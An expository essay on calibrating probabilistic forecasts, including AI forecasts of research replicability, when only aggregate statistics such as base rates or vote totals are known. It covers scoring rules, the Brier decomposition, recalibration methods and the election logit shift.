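# Calibrating AI confidence with aggregate statistics when individual answers are unknown

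## Calibration, scoring rules and questions without answers

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predictions come true. A weather service is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when it forecasts a 70% chance of rain, on about 20% of the days when it forecasts 20%, and so on for every other probability it states. The same standard applies to doctors, betting markets and machine learning models. Checking calibration normally means collecting forecasts and comparing them with the answers once they are known. When the individual answers are unavailable, people may still have statistics about groups of questions, and researchers have tried several ways of using them.

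Suppose an AI system reads 100 recent research claims and gives each one a probability of holding up if somebody repeats the study. Nobody will repeat any of the studies soon, but 40% of past claims of this kind held up, and the system's probabilities average 60%. If the new claims resemble the old ones, the system is too optimistic by about 20 percentage points on average. But we can't tell from the 40% figure which claims deserve a lower probability, or whether the claims at 90% are more likely to hold up than the claims at 30%.

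The imagined case has a real counterpart in a competition that the Center for Open Science, an American nonprofit, launched in 2025 and describes in *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. Teams built automated systems that scored research claims from 0 to 1 on the chance that a new sample of data would support them. The organisers had 303 answers over three rounds, so the competition shows errors that would stay hidden in the imagined case.

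### The basic terms

A forecast is a stated probability that a claim is true or that an event will happen. The answer is the truth about that one question (machine learning researchers call it a label), and a question is resolved once its answer is known. For yes-or-no questions, the definition of perfect calibration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use comes to this:

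P(claim is true | forecast = p) = p, for every p in use.

Calibration has to hold at each confidence level separately. Mean calibration is much weaker, requiring only that the average forecast equal the share of questions that turn out true. A forecaster can meet it while being wrong at every level, provided the errors cancel.

Mean calibration is weak but still useful for some purposes. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines forecasts as calibrated on a finite set of events when they add up to the number of events that occur. The total doesn't identify which events occur, but Höltgen argues that it is enough for someone who cares equally about each event. For example, a funder who will pay the same sum for every claim that holds up can set a budget from the total, but can't use it to pick the ten safest claims out of the hundred.

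That second funder needs discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate true claims from false ones, regardless of the exact probabilities given. In the first round of the replication challenge, the fifth of claims with the highest scores held up only four percentage points more often than the fifth with the lowest. In the second round, about 78% of the highest-scoring fifth held up, compared with about 33% of the lowest. A forecaster can discriminate perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example by giving 52% to every true claim and 51% to every false one. A forecaster who gives 40% to all of the hundred claims in the imagined case may be calibrated but doesn't help the funder choose among them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about base-rate forecasts in general.

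The base rate is the share of claims in a population that are true, so it depends on the population and on what counts as true. The largest recent measurement for social science, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that 49.3% of 164 papers replicated by the most common criterion, a statistically significant result in the original direction. The rate ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines, and from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of a successful replication. Base rates also change. In the challenge, 52% and 55% of claims held up in the first two rounds, but only 46% did in the third. The third-round teams had the earlier outcomes for training, and the Center for Open Science suspects that these anchored their forecasts about ten points too high. It also warns that the third round had only 41 claims, which came from a different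 replication project.

The confidence distribution describes how often a forecaster uses each level of confidence across a set of questions. One system may rate every claim between 40% and 60%, while another rates half near 5% and half near 95%. Anyone can compute this distribution without knowing any answers, but a plausible-looking distribution is poor evidence of skill. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that automated systems came modestly close to the distribution of human experts' judgments but failed to tell replicable claims from the rest.

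The last term is the log-odds of a forecast p, log(p/(1 − p)). It is zero at 50%, positive above that, negative below, and unbounded in both directions. Statisticians prefer to adjust probabilities on this scale because no adjustment can push a forecast past 0 or 1. Adding 0.405 to the log-odds (with natural logarithms) raises a 50% forecast to 60%, but a 95% forecast only to about 96.6%.

### Scoring rules

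A scoring rule turns a forecast and an answer into a penalty. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim probability p of being true, and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is (p − y)², averaged over the questions. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which is −log p if the claim is true and −log(1 − p) if it is false. Lower is better for both. They differ most on confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% on a false claim gets a Brier score of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of 4.6, on a scale with no maximum.

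Someone who always says 50% gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever the answers. Automated systems have had trouble beating even this low baseline. No team beat it in the first round of the replication challenge. All fifteen did in the second, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*, and eight of fifteen did in the third.

Both scores are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it really holds. In their review, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They credit the log score to Good in 1952 and the first clear statement of the general condition to McCarthy in 1956. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the forecaster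 believes the claim has probability q and reports p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report p, and the first is zero only when p = q. Reporting a probability above or below q therefore increases the expected penalty. The expected penalty under the log score, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), also has its only minimum at p = q.

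Proper scoring rules still require answers. Properness is a guarantee about the expected score, but both formulas include y, so nobody can compute an actual score without it.

### What the Brier score is made of

A single score mixes calibration with discrimination. To separate them, sort the questions by forecast and look at what share came true at each level. Frederick Sanders took a first step in this direction in 1963 and Allan Murphy arrived at the three-part version in 1973, as Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, recounts:

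Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of forecasts at that level that came true. Meteorologists call it reliability, although a high value is bad. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall base rate. Outcome uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, and the forecaster can't control it.

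For example, a forecaster might assign a probability of 80% to 50 claims, of which 70% come true, and 20% to another 50, of which 30% come true. The base rate across all 100 claims is then 50%.

- Calibration error: the forecast misses the observed share by 0.10 at both levels, and 0.10² = 0.01.
- Resolution: the observed shares, 0.70 and 0.30, both lie 0.20 from the base rate, and 0.20² = 0.04.
- Outcome uncertainty: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

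The score is 0.01 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.22. If the forecaster had said 70% and 30% instead, the first term would be zero and the score would be 0.21. Recalibration can improve the score by at most that 0.01, and any further improvement requires knowing more about the claims.

The outcome uncertainty is also the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate. A forecast is therefore useful when its resolution exceeds its calibration error, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes. With a base rate of 40%, always saying 40% scores 0.24 and always saying 50% scores 0.25, so knowing the base rate alone improves the score only slightly. Resolution ignores direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) shows that a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong has the highest possible resolution, but also a calibration error of 1. *Reliability, Sufficiency,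 and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves that every strictly proper score, including the log score, has a three-part decomposition like the Brier score's.

A different split, due to Frank Yates in 1982, comes closer to the question about the 40%. Hebling Vieira gives it as

Brier score = Var(forecasts) + Var(answers) − 2 Cov(forecasts, answers) + (mean forecast − base rate)².

All of these terms except the covariance can be computed for the 100 unchecked claims. The variance and mean of the forecasts come from the confidence distribution. For yes-or-no answers, the base rate fixes the variance, here 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The last term, the squared difference between the mean forecast and the base rate, is (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04, a penalty as large as the whole benefit of resolution in the worked example. The covariance depends on whether the high forecasts went to the true claims,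 so it cannot be computed from totals for the whole population.

### Expected calibration error and the usual repairs

Machine learning papers more often report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The recipe is to divide the range of confidence into bins, take the gap between average confidence and observed frequency in each, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the n questions:

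ECE = Σ (questions in bin / n) × |observed frequency − average confidence|.

In the worked example both gaps are 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10. Bins are necessary because a model may never state exactly the same probability twice, and the result depends somewhat on how the analyst draws them. A bar chart of the same bins shows which confidence levels are poorly calibrated. In the first round of the replication challenge, about half of the claims in every bin replicated, no matter how confident the systems were. In the second round, the observed rates rose with confidence, but they were higher than the stated probabilities in the bottom three bins and lower in the top one, so the systems were overconfident at both ends. Unlike the Brier score, ECE does not measure discrimination, so a system that states the base rate for every claim has an ECE of zero.

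The standard repair for a gap of this kind is to fit a curve that turns stated probabilities into better ones. Platt scaling uses a curve with two parameters:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

The multiplier a stretches or compresses the forecasts around 50%, and the constant b moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling keeps only the multiplier, dividing the log-odds by a number T called the temperature. A temperature above 1 pulls forecasts toward 50%. In the worked example, a temperature of about 1.64 turns 80% into 70% and 20% into 30%, which removes the miscalibration completely. A positive multiplier preserves the ranking of the claims, and therefore discrimination. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, find the idea in a 1958 paper by David Cox, who used the multiplier to test whether a set of probabilities varied too much or too little.

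These repairs are simple but work well. Guo and colleagues took an image-recognition network that sorted photographs into 100 classes and cut its ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting one temperature. More recently, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) fitted a flexible rising curve (isotonic regression) to a language model's stated confidence in answering questions from PopQA, a trivia dataset, and reduced the ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. Better models still need some repair. Reinforcement learning after the initial training tends to damage the calibration of language models, and Xu and colleagues cite evidence from prediction markets that leading models state probabilities higher than the observed frequencies.

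In every case above, a, b or T is chosen by minimising a penalty over questions with known answers. The image network needed 5,000 labelled photographs that it had not trained on. Small sets are risky because, as Mattei and Loureiro point out, if the model makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which turns every forecast into a certainty. Guo and colleagues also assume that the answered questions come from the same distribution as the ones the model will face later. Without individual answers, a known base rate can set the constant b (the logit shift), but it cannot by itself set the multiplier.

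### Why answers go missing, and what may remain

A forecast about 2060 can't be checked in time to help anyone recalibrate this year. Counterfactual questions can never be settled, because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that wasn't adopted. Xu and colleagues list one benchmark that avoids this problem by asking about events in a simulated world, though it is uncertain whether skill there transfers to real forecasting. Other questions have answers that are secret, such as a ballot, a patient's diagnosis or a company's internal test. Open research questions may stay open indefinitely, and by the time someone settles a conjecture, the forecast is usually no longer useful.

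Cost can also leave questions unanswered. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) gives the expense and slowness of direct replication as the reason for forecasting replications. SCORE, a research programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, drew claims from 3,900 papers for assessment and replicated claims from 164, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Psychology supplied 24.4% of the original papers but 35.4% of the completed replications, because feasibility and the availability of willing researchers decided which studies went ahead. The answers that do arrive may therefore be a skewed sample of the answers one wants.

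Several kinds of aggregate information can survive when individual answers do not:

- One base rate for the whole population, like the 40% in the imagined case.
- A full confidence distribution that a well-calibrated forecaster ought to show on questions of this kind.
- Group totals, meaning the number or share of true claims in each of many groups. Election offices publish vote counts by precinct while each ballot stays secret.
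- The forecasts of a reference model, a second forecaster that people have grounds to think is calibrated, even if it knows less about each question.
- The judgments of other forecasters on the same questions. In SCORE, two methods of collecting human predictions reached success rates of 76% and 78% at calling replication outcomes, by their best-performing measures.

Even the crudest statistic on the list, the base rate, can reveal miscalibration when no individual answers are known. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that gives a 10% chance of success to half of a set of investments and 70% to the other half. Its forecasts average 40%. If a trustworthy source puts the base rate at 50%, the model cannot be calibrated, whichever investments succeed. Correcting the forecasts is harder than detecting the error, because the ten-point shortfall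 could come from the first half, the second half or both.

The proposal is to use such aggregates, instead of answers to individual questions, to correct a forecaster's stated probabilities.

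## Why population totals do not determine calibration

A forecaster is fully corrected only when it is calibrated at every level of confidence. Population totals can be used to check only the weakest of several grades of calibration, because a base rate or a confidence distribution describes the whole set of questions at once. A forecaster can match both and still be badly wrong at each level of confidence.

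### Grades of calibration

Medical statisticians have ranked the grades most explicitly, since doctors act on predicted risks one patient at a time. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, distinguish four:

- Mean calibration: the average predicted risk is right.
- Weak calibration: fitting the two-parameter curve of Platt scaling to the outcomes gives a multiplier of 1 and a constant of 0, so neither a shift nor a stretch would improve the forecasts.
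- Moderate calibration: the predicted risks are right at every level, which is calibration in the ordinary sense.
- Strong calibration: the predicted risk is right for every combination of the patient characteristics that the model uses.

Each grade of calibration implies the weaker ones, but no grade implies a stronger one. In the earlier worked example, the forecaster's 80% forecasts came true 70% of the time, and the 20% forecasts came true 30% of the time. That forecaster has mean calibration but not weak calibration, because the forecasts are too extreme.

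A forecaster who uses only three levels of confidence can be weakly calibrated without being moderately calibrated. Suppose the forecaster uses 20%, 50% and 80% equally often, and those predictions come true 25%, 40% and 85% of the time, respectively. Every stated probability is wrong, but the fitted curve has a multiplier of exactly 1 and a constant of exactly 0 because the five-point errors at the ends offset the ten-point error in the middle.

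Moderate calibration can hide errors about subgroups. A forecaster who says 50% for every claim is moderately calibrated if half of them are true, even if 80% of the claims from large studies are true and only 20% of those from small ones. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration utopian. In their simulations, a model of the correct form developed on 10,000 patients still gave somewhat wrong risks for particular combinations of characteristics, and the errors nearly disappeared only with 10 million. They recommend aiming for moderate calibration and checking it with at least 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

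Forecasts of a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, allow a more demanding comparison of totals. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) defines marginal calibration as agreement between the average of the forecast distributions and the long-run distribution of outcomes. For every threshold, such as freezing or 30 degrees, the average forecast probability that the temperature falls below it must match how often it does.

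Forecasts can match outcomes in aggregate and still point in the wrong direction. In one example, a number μ is drawn each day from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome then varies around μ with variance 1. A "sign-biased" forecaster centres each day's forecast on −μ, predicting cold on warm days and warmth on cold ones. Because μ and −μ have the same distribution, the average of the forecast distributions over many days still matches the distribution of outcomes.

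A yes-or-no question has only one threshold, so marginal calibration reduces to mean calibration. One can still compare a forecaster's confidence distribution with the one a calibrated forecaster would show, which is the idea behind quantile matching. But a forecaster can also pass that comparison while being miscalibrated at every confidence level.

### Three forecasters with the same totals

Suppose three forecasters each assign a probability of 90% to 50 claims and 10% to the other 50, and half of the 100 claims are true. For each forecaster, let f be the share of the 90% group that is true. Because half of all the claims are true, the share of the 10% group that is true must be 1 − f.

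In the 90% group, a true claim costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and a false one costs 0.9² = 0.81. The average penalty is

0.01f + 0.81(1 − f) = 0.81 − 0.8f.

The 10% group has the same average penalty, since a share f of its claims are false, with a penalty of 0.01 each, and the rest are true, with a penalty of 0.81 each. The Brier score for all 100 claims is therefore 0.81 − 0.8f.

| True in the 90% group (f) | True in the 10% group | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
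|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

All three forecasters have the same confidence distribution, average forecast and base rate, but only the one with f = 0.9 is calibrated. In Yates's version of the Brier score, the terms that can be computed from totals are identical for all three. The forecasts have variance 0.16, the answers have variance 0.25, and the gap between the means is zero. The scores differ only because of the covariance between forecasts and answers, which is 0.16 for the calibrated forecaster and 0 and −0.16 for the other two.

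The forecaster with f = 0.1 has resolution as good as the calibrated forecaster's. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a forecast as two separate acts, sorting the questions into bins and attaching a number to each bin. This forecaster has sorted the claims very well but swapped the numbers. Swapping them back would lower its score from 0.73 to 0.09, but the same swap would raise the calibrated forecaster's score from 0.09 to 0.73. Without answers, nobody can tell which of the two forecasters they have.

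Forecasters do make errors of this size. The systems in the first round of the replication challenge resembled the forecaster with f = 0.5. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote figures from the psychologist Philip Tetlock on ten-year forecasts of politics and financial markets. Optimistic pundits gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, and 15% of them happened. Pessimistic pundits gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, and 12% of them happened.

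Whether the difference matters depends on what people do with the forecasts. A funder who backs all 100 claims with equal sums gets 50 successes in every case, as Höltgen's argument about equal stakes implies. Another funder backs only the claims with forecasts above 50%, gaining one unit for each that holds up and losing one for each that fails. This funder gains 40 units if f = 0.9, breaks even if f = 0.5, and loses 40 units if f = 0.1.

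### The pairing argument

The example follows a general pattern:

1. Anyone can record a forecaster's probabilities on unanswered questions, so the confidence distribution is available.
2. The aggregate statistic gives the number of true claims.
3. Calibration depends on how many true claims received each forecast.
4. Many different pairings of forecasts with answers fit the same confidence distribution and the same number of true claims, and these pairings differ in calibration.

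The two totals together therefore do not determine whether the forecaster is calibrated. The first two premises assume better information than we usually have, since a real base rate usually has some error and may come from a somewhat different population. The third premise restates the definition of calibration, and the example of the three forecasters above proves the fourth.

With two levels of confidence, the totals leave one number undetermined. In this example, it is the number of true claims among those given 90% confidence, which can be anything from 0 to 50. With ten levels, the totals leave nine numbers undetermined. Collecting more questions makes the totals more precise but does not reduce how many numbers are undetermined. Totals for many separate groups can, if the groups differ enough in their mix of forecasts.

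The totals can still expose some miscalibration, as in the earlier investment example, because the expected calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between the average forecast and the base rate. But a gap of zero does not prove calibration unless the forecaster gives every claim the same probability.

It is reasonable to assume that forecasters' confident claims are rarely mostly false. But this is an assumption about how confidence is paired with outcomes, so it has to come from somewhere other than the totals. Even then, if all we know is that f is above 0.5, the Brier score could lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.41.

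The same ambiguity arises when comparing several forecasters. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) estimate classifiers' error rates from how often they agree. Without further assumptions, they note, reversing every assumed true answer and subtracting every error rate from one would fit the evidence equally well. They resolve this by assuming that most of the classifiers do better than chance, or by using logical constraints, such as that no noun phrase names both a city and an animal. Their method then estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points on four real datasets. Such assumptions or constraints can therefore substitute for known answers, at least when estimating a classifier's overall accuracy.

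### Adding answers from another population

A forecaster often has a record on older questions, which might supply the missing pairing. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) examine how far it can in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They imagine an analyst with unlimited answered questions from an old population and unlimited unanswered questions from a new one, so the analyst knows everything about the new questions except their answers.

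They prove that this analyst can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the new population only if assumptions about what has changed determine the probability of each answer given each question's features. Those probabilities give the best possible predictor, so estimating accuracy without answers is, in general, as hard as finding that predictor. This theorem about accuracy also applies to calibration, because anyone who knew what share of claims was true at each confidence level could combine those shares to get the accuracy. If the accuracy can't be determined, neither can the calibration curve.

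The result no longer holds under either of two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of questions changes, but the chance of each answer given the question's features stays the same. The old population must also contain every kind of question found in the new one. Under label shift, the share of true claims changes, but the distribution of features within true claims and within false claims stays the same.

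Suppose that half of the answered claims are true, and that 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones come from large studies. A forecaster who assigns a probability of 80% to claims from large studies and 20% to the rest is calibrated on the answered claims. Among the new claims, 62% come from large studies, compared with 50% of the answered claims.

- If this is covariate shift, 80% and 20% are still the right forecasts, and about 57% of the new claims are true.
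- If it is label shift, 70% of the new claims must be true, and the right forecasts are about 90% and 37%.

The unanswered questions look identical in both cases. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves and conclude that no single method can be right under both assumptions.

A base rate would help a lot here, because 57% and 70% are easy to tell apart. But it can show which explanation is right only because the example allows just two. If study size had stopped predicting anything, the new claims would look the same, and the base rate could be 57%, 70% or any other figure.

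Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimator. It chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of old questions above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those questions. The share of new questions above the same threshold is then the estimate of accuracy on them. In their experiments, mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But their theorem implies that it must fail under some changes, and it doesn't measure calibration. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) shows that the estimate depends only on how the method ranks the predictions by confidence. With two classes, pulling every confidence toward 50% by the same rule would therefore change the calibration but not the estimate.

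### Calibration with almost no knowledge

A person who knows only a total can still produce calibrated forecasts, even though totals are little help in judging whether forecasts are calibrated. Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a weather forecaster who always states the long-run frequency of rain is calibrated. This is because the forecaster uses only one level of confidence, which makes mean calibration and full calibration the same.

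Anyone who knows the base rate in the 90%/10% example can therefore guarantee calibration by replacing every forecast with 50%. The Brier score then becomes 0.25, which is better than the original score if f is below 0.7 and worse if f is above 0.7. We cannot tell from the base rate which is the case.

Foster and Hart give an example in which the loss would be large. If it rains on every odd day and never on even days, a forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated but scores 0.0625, much better than the calibrated forecaster who always says 50%.

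Dawid's main result applies to a coherent forecaster, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. If a rule that does not look ahead selects an infinite series of days, such as all the days when the forecast was near 30%, the forecaster must be certain that the long-run frequency of rain on those days will match the average forecast. The proof treats the forecast errors as a fair game, in which the forecaster always expects an error of zero, and shows that their average shrinks to zero.

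Dawid found this consequence troubling. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent one has to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, and so can't coherently recalibrate after a bad run. In a comment printed with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that coherence is a very mild requirement. Somebody who is certain that it will rain on every odd day and stay dry on every even day is coherent, whatever the actual weather. On either view, a forecaster's own assurance that it is calibrated is not evidence that it is.

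The theorem also assumes that the forecaster keeps learning the answers. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) considers forecasters who get no answers along the way. For a set of events that look interchangeable, such a forecaster, if coherent, expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent.

Open research questions often fail this condition. Suppose 100 claims all rest on one experimental technique. A forecaster thinks the technique is equally likely to be sound, in which case 90% of the claims are true, or flawed, in which case 30% are. The right probability for each claim is 60%, but the forecaster knows in advance that the share of true claims will be either 90% or 30%, so its forecasts will be miscalibrated by 30 points either way. A base rate can correct this kind of error because the uncertainty is about the total.

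### Calibration as a test and as a goal

A forecaster that doesn't know the base rate can still achieve calibration if it sees past outcomes, but no fixed rule guarantees this. Oakes (1985) showed that any coherent forecaster can be made miscalibrated if the chance of rain is allowed to depend on the forecast. For example, it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry otherwise. But Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster that randomises can make its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies arbitrarily closely for any sequence of outcomes.

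Their 2011 paper gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game. The forecaster may announce only multiples of 1/k (0%, 10%, 20% and so on if k is 10) and tries to keep its calibration error low, while nature tries to raise it. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, including any randomising, it could calculate the chance of rain each day and announce the nearest allowed value. Over a long enough period, its error would be small. The minimax theorem of game theory says that in such a game, a player who doesn't know the other's strategy can do just as well by randomising suitably. So some randomised forecasting rule must, without using any meteorology, keep the expected error small against every sequence of weather.

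Foster and Vohra also report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. If a test produces a result after a finite number of outcomes, and a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost always pass it, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can also pass it with high probability.

These results weaken calibration as evidence of expertise. They are less useful for questions whose answers are unknown, because the randomised rule adjusts itself using past outcomes. Foster and Hart have a simpler procedure that preserves a forecaster's expertise. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same forecast. In the long run, this removes all the calibration error from the Brier score without making the sorting worse. But it too requires a steady supply of answers at each level of confidence.

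Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score and not by a calibration test alone. For forecasts of quantities, Gneiting and colleagues similarly recommend making the forecast distributions as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated.

Calibration is still worth having, because it protects the people who act on the forecasts. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that a forecaster whose calibration error vanishes under the Brier score also has a vanishing calibration error under every other bounded proper score. The theorem does not cover the log score, which is unbounded. The paper also shows that this property is equivalent to a guarantee about decisions. Someone who always takes the best action for the stated probability will have no reason, looking back over a long run, to wish they had taken a different action whenever the forecast was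 any given probability p.

Van Calster and colleagues prove a related result for medicine, that acting on moderately calibrated risks is never worse than treating everybody or treating nobody. Mean calibration does not guarantee this. Suppose one success offsets four failures for the funder, who therefore backs any claim with at least a 20% chance of success. Relying on the forecaster with f = 0.5, the funder backs the 90% group and gets 25 successes and 25 failures, worth 25 − 25/4 = 18.75 units. Ignoring the forecasts and backing all 100 claims would have yielded 37.5 units.

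## Adjusting forecasts to a known base rate

A known base rate can improve forecasts, even though it is not enough to prove that the forecaster is calibrated. The usual method is to add the same constant to the log-odds of every forecast so that the average forecast matches the known rate. Political analysts call this the logit shift and use it to reconcile their models with vote counts.

### The logit shift in elections

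An American campaign often wants to know which voters backed its party last time, so that it can concentrate on them in the next race. Its statistical model gives each voter a probability of having voted Democratic. Ballots are secret, so nobody can check these probabilities one voter at a time, but the precinct reports its total after the election, and the probabilities almost never add up to it. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, analyse the standard repair. If D is the number of Democratic votes, the analyst looks for the constant s that makes the formula

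new log-odds = old log-odds + s

produce probabilities whose sum is D.

If a model gives 100 voters in a precinct a 60% chance of having voted Democratic and another 100 an 80% chance, its probabilities add up to 140 Democratic votes. If the official count is 120, the forecasts can be corrected by adding the same number, s, to each voter's log-odds. The sum rises with s, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. The sum is 118.5 at s = −0.5 and 129.6 at s = −0.25, so the right value lies between them. It is about −0.47, which lowers 60% to 48.5% and 80% to 71.5%.

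The voters in a precinct keep their original order, so the shift cannot improve discrimination among them.

Many other adjustments would also make the probabilities add up to 120. The logit shift is the one that changes the original forecasts least, if we measure change by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an old probability p and a new probability x, it is

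x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

Rosenman and Olivella prove this with the standard conditions for constrained optimisation. A simpler argument starts from the fact that raising one voter's probability slightly and lowering another's by the same amount keeps the sum at D. As x increases, a voter's divergence grows at the rate log-odds(x) − log-odds(p), which is the distance that voter's probability has already moved on the log-odds scale. If two voters' probabilities had moved by different distances, a small trade between them would reduce the total divergence. At the minimum, every voter's probability must therefore have moved by the same distance, which is a logit shift.

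### The exact update for a known total

The logit shift also approximates an exact calculation. Suppose the original probabilities were right and the voters chose independently. Once the total is public, the correct probability for each voter is the chance that this voter chose the Democrat, given that exactly D voters did.

Three voters are few enough to work this out by hand. Their original probabilities are 20%, 50% and 80%, and the precinct reports one Democratic vote. The chance that the vote came from the 80% voter alone is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. It is 0.08 for the 50% voter and 0.02 for the 20% voter. Dividing each by their sum, 0.42, gives each voter's exact updated probability.

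| Original forecast | Exact update | Logit shift |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 19.0% | 28.9% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 61.9% |

The logit shift does badly here because it divides all three voters' odds by the same factor, about 2.46, whereas the exact update divides them by 5, 4.25 and 1.25 respectively.

In a large precinct, these individual divisors become almost identical. Rosenman and Olivella prove that the common divisor lies between the smallest and largest individual ones. They also show that every individual divisor lies between two ratios that depend only on the precinct as a whole:

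P(total = D + 1) / P(total = D) and P(total = D) / P(total = D − 1).

With three voters, these ratios are 1 and 5.25. As the number of voters grows, the two ratios close in on each other. The resulting error in each probability is of order

1 / Σ p(1 − p),

where the sum runs over all the voters and equals the variance of the vote total. The error therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of voters, and more slowly if most of the forecasts are near 0 or 1.

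Rosenman and Olivella tested the approximation by simulating 1,000 voters, with forecasts drawn from six differently shaped distributions and an observed total 20% above or below the expected one. The typical (root-mean-square) difference between the shift and the exact update ranged from 0.00015 to 0.00048, or less than a twentieth of a percentage point. In the published version of the paper, *Recalibration of Predicted Probabilities Using the "Logit Shift"* (2023), Rosenman, McCartan and Olivella found the approximation highly accurate with only 100 voters, compared with about 1,000 in an average American precinct.

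These results show that the shift reproduces the exact update, but the exact update may be the wrong target. As Rosenman and Olivella acknowledge, it assumes the original forecasts are correct and attributes the whole miss to chance. Large misses, however, are much better evidence of a biased model than of bad luck. If the forecasts are correct and the voters independent, the total in the precinct of 200 voters has a standard deviation of about 6.3 votes, so a miss of 20 votes would happen roughly once in 500 precincts. In the simulation with evenly spread forecasts, a 20% miss is nearly eight standard deviations.

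The shift may still be a good way to correct a biased model, for a different reason. If the forecasts come from a logistic regression, shifting them is the same as changing the model's intercept, so it fixes the error completely when only the intercept is wrong. The analyst cannot tell from the total whether anything else is wrong.

Rosenman and colleagues point out that matching the total can also make correct forecasts worse. Suppose each of 100 voters had a 50% chance of voting Democratic, and 55 of them did. A probability of 55% is then better for guessing who voted Democratic that day, but 50% is still the right forecast for the next election if the voters' underlying chances have not changed.

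### When the errors differ between voters

A single constant shifts every forecast in the same direction. Rosenman and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns Black voters a 70% chance of voting Democratic, when their true rate is 80%, and White voters a 30% chance, when their true rate is 20%. If White voters make up 90% of the electorate, the model predicts that the Democrat will get 34% of the vote, but the candidate gets 26%. The shift that closes this gap lowers the forecast for White voters to about 22%, which is nearly right. But it also lowers the forecast for Black voters to about 61%, which increases the error for that group from 10 points to 19.

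In this example, the average squared error falls from 0.010 to about 0.004. An analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would miss the harm to the smaller group. Rosenman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with precincts that were 70%, 80% and 90% White. The forecasts improved for White voters and worsened for Black voters in every setting.

They recommend applying the shift in the smallest areas with published totals, as long as each has enough voters for the approximation to work. Small areas tend to be more homogeneous. In the 2020 census, 39.8% of voting-age Americans belonged to a racial or ethnic minority nationwide, but only 12.9% were in a minority within their own census block. Using small areas doesn't solve the problem for people who are outnumbered even in their own block.

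One can also model the polls and the totals together instead of correcting the polls afterwards. Niitsoo, Rebane and Jüristo (2026) tested a joint model of this kind in *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation*. They compared it with what they consider the state of the art, the shift that the political scientists Yair Ghitza and Andrew Gelman introduced in 2013. The joint model estimates turnout for each combination of age, gender, education, nationality and region, and has a separate term for people's tendency to exaggerate how often they vote.

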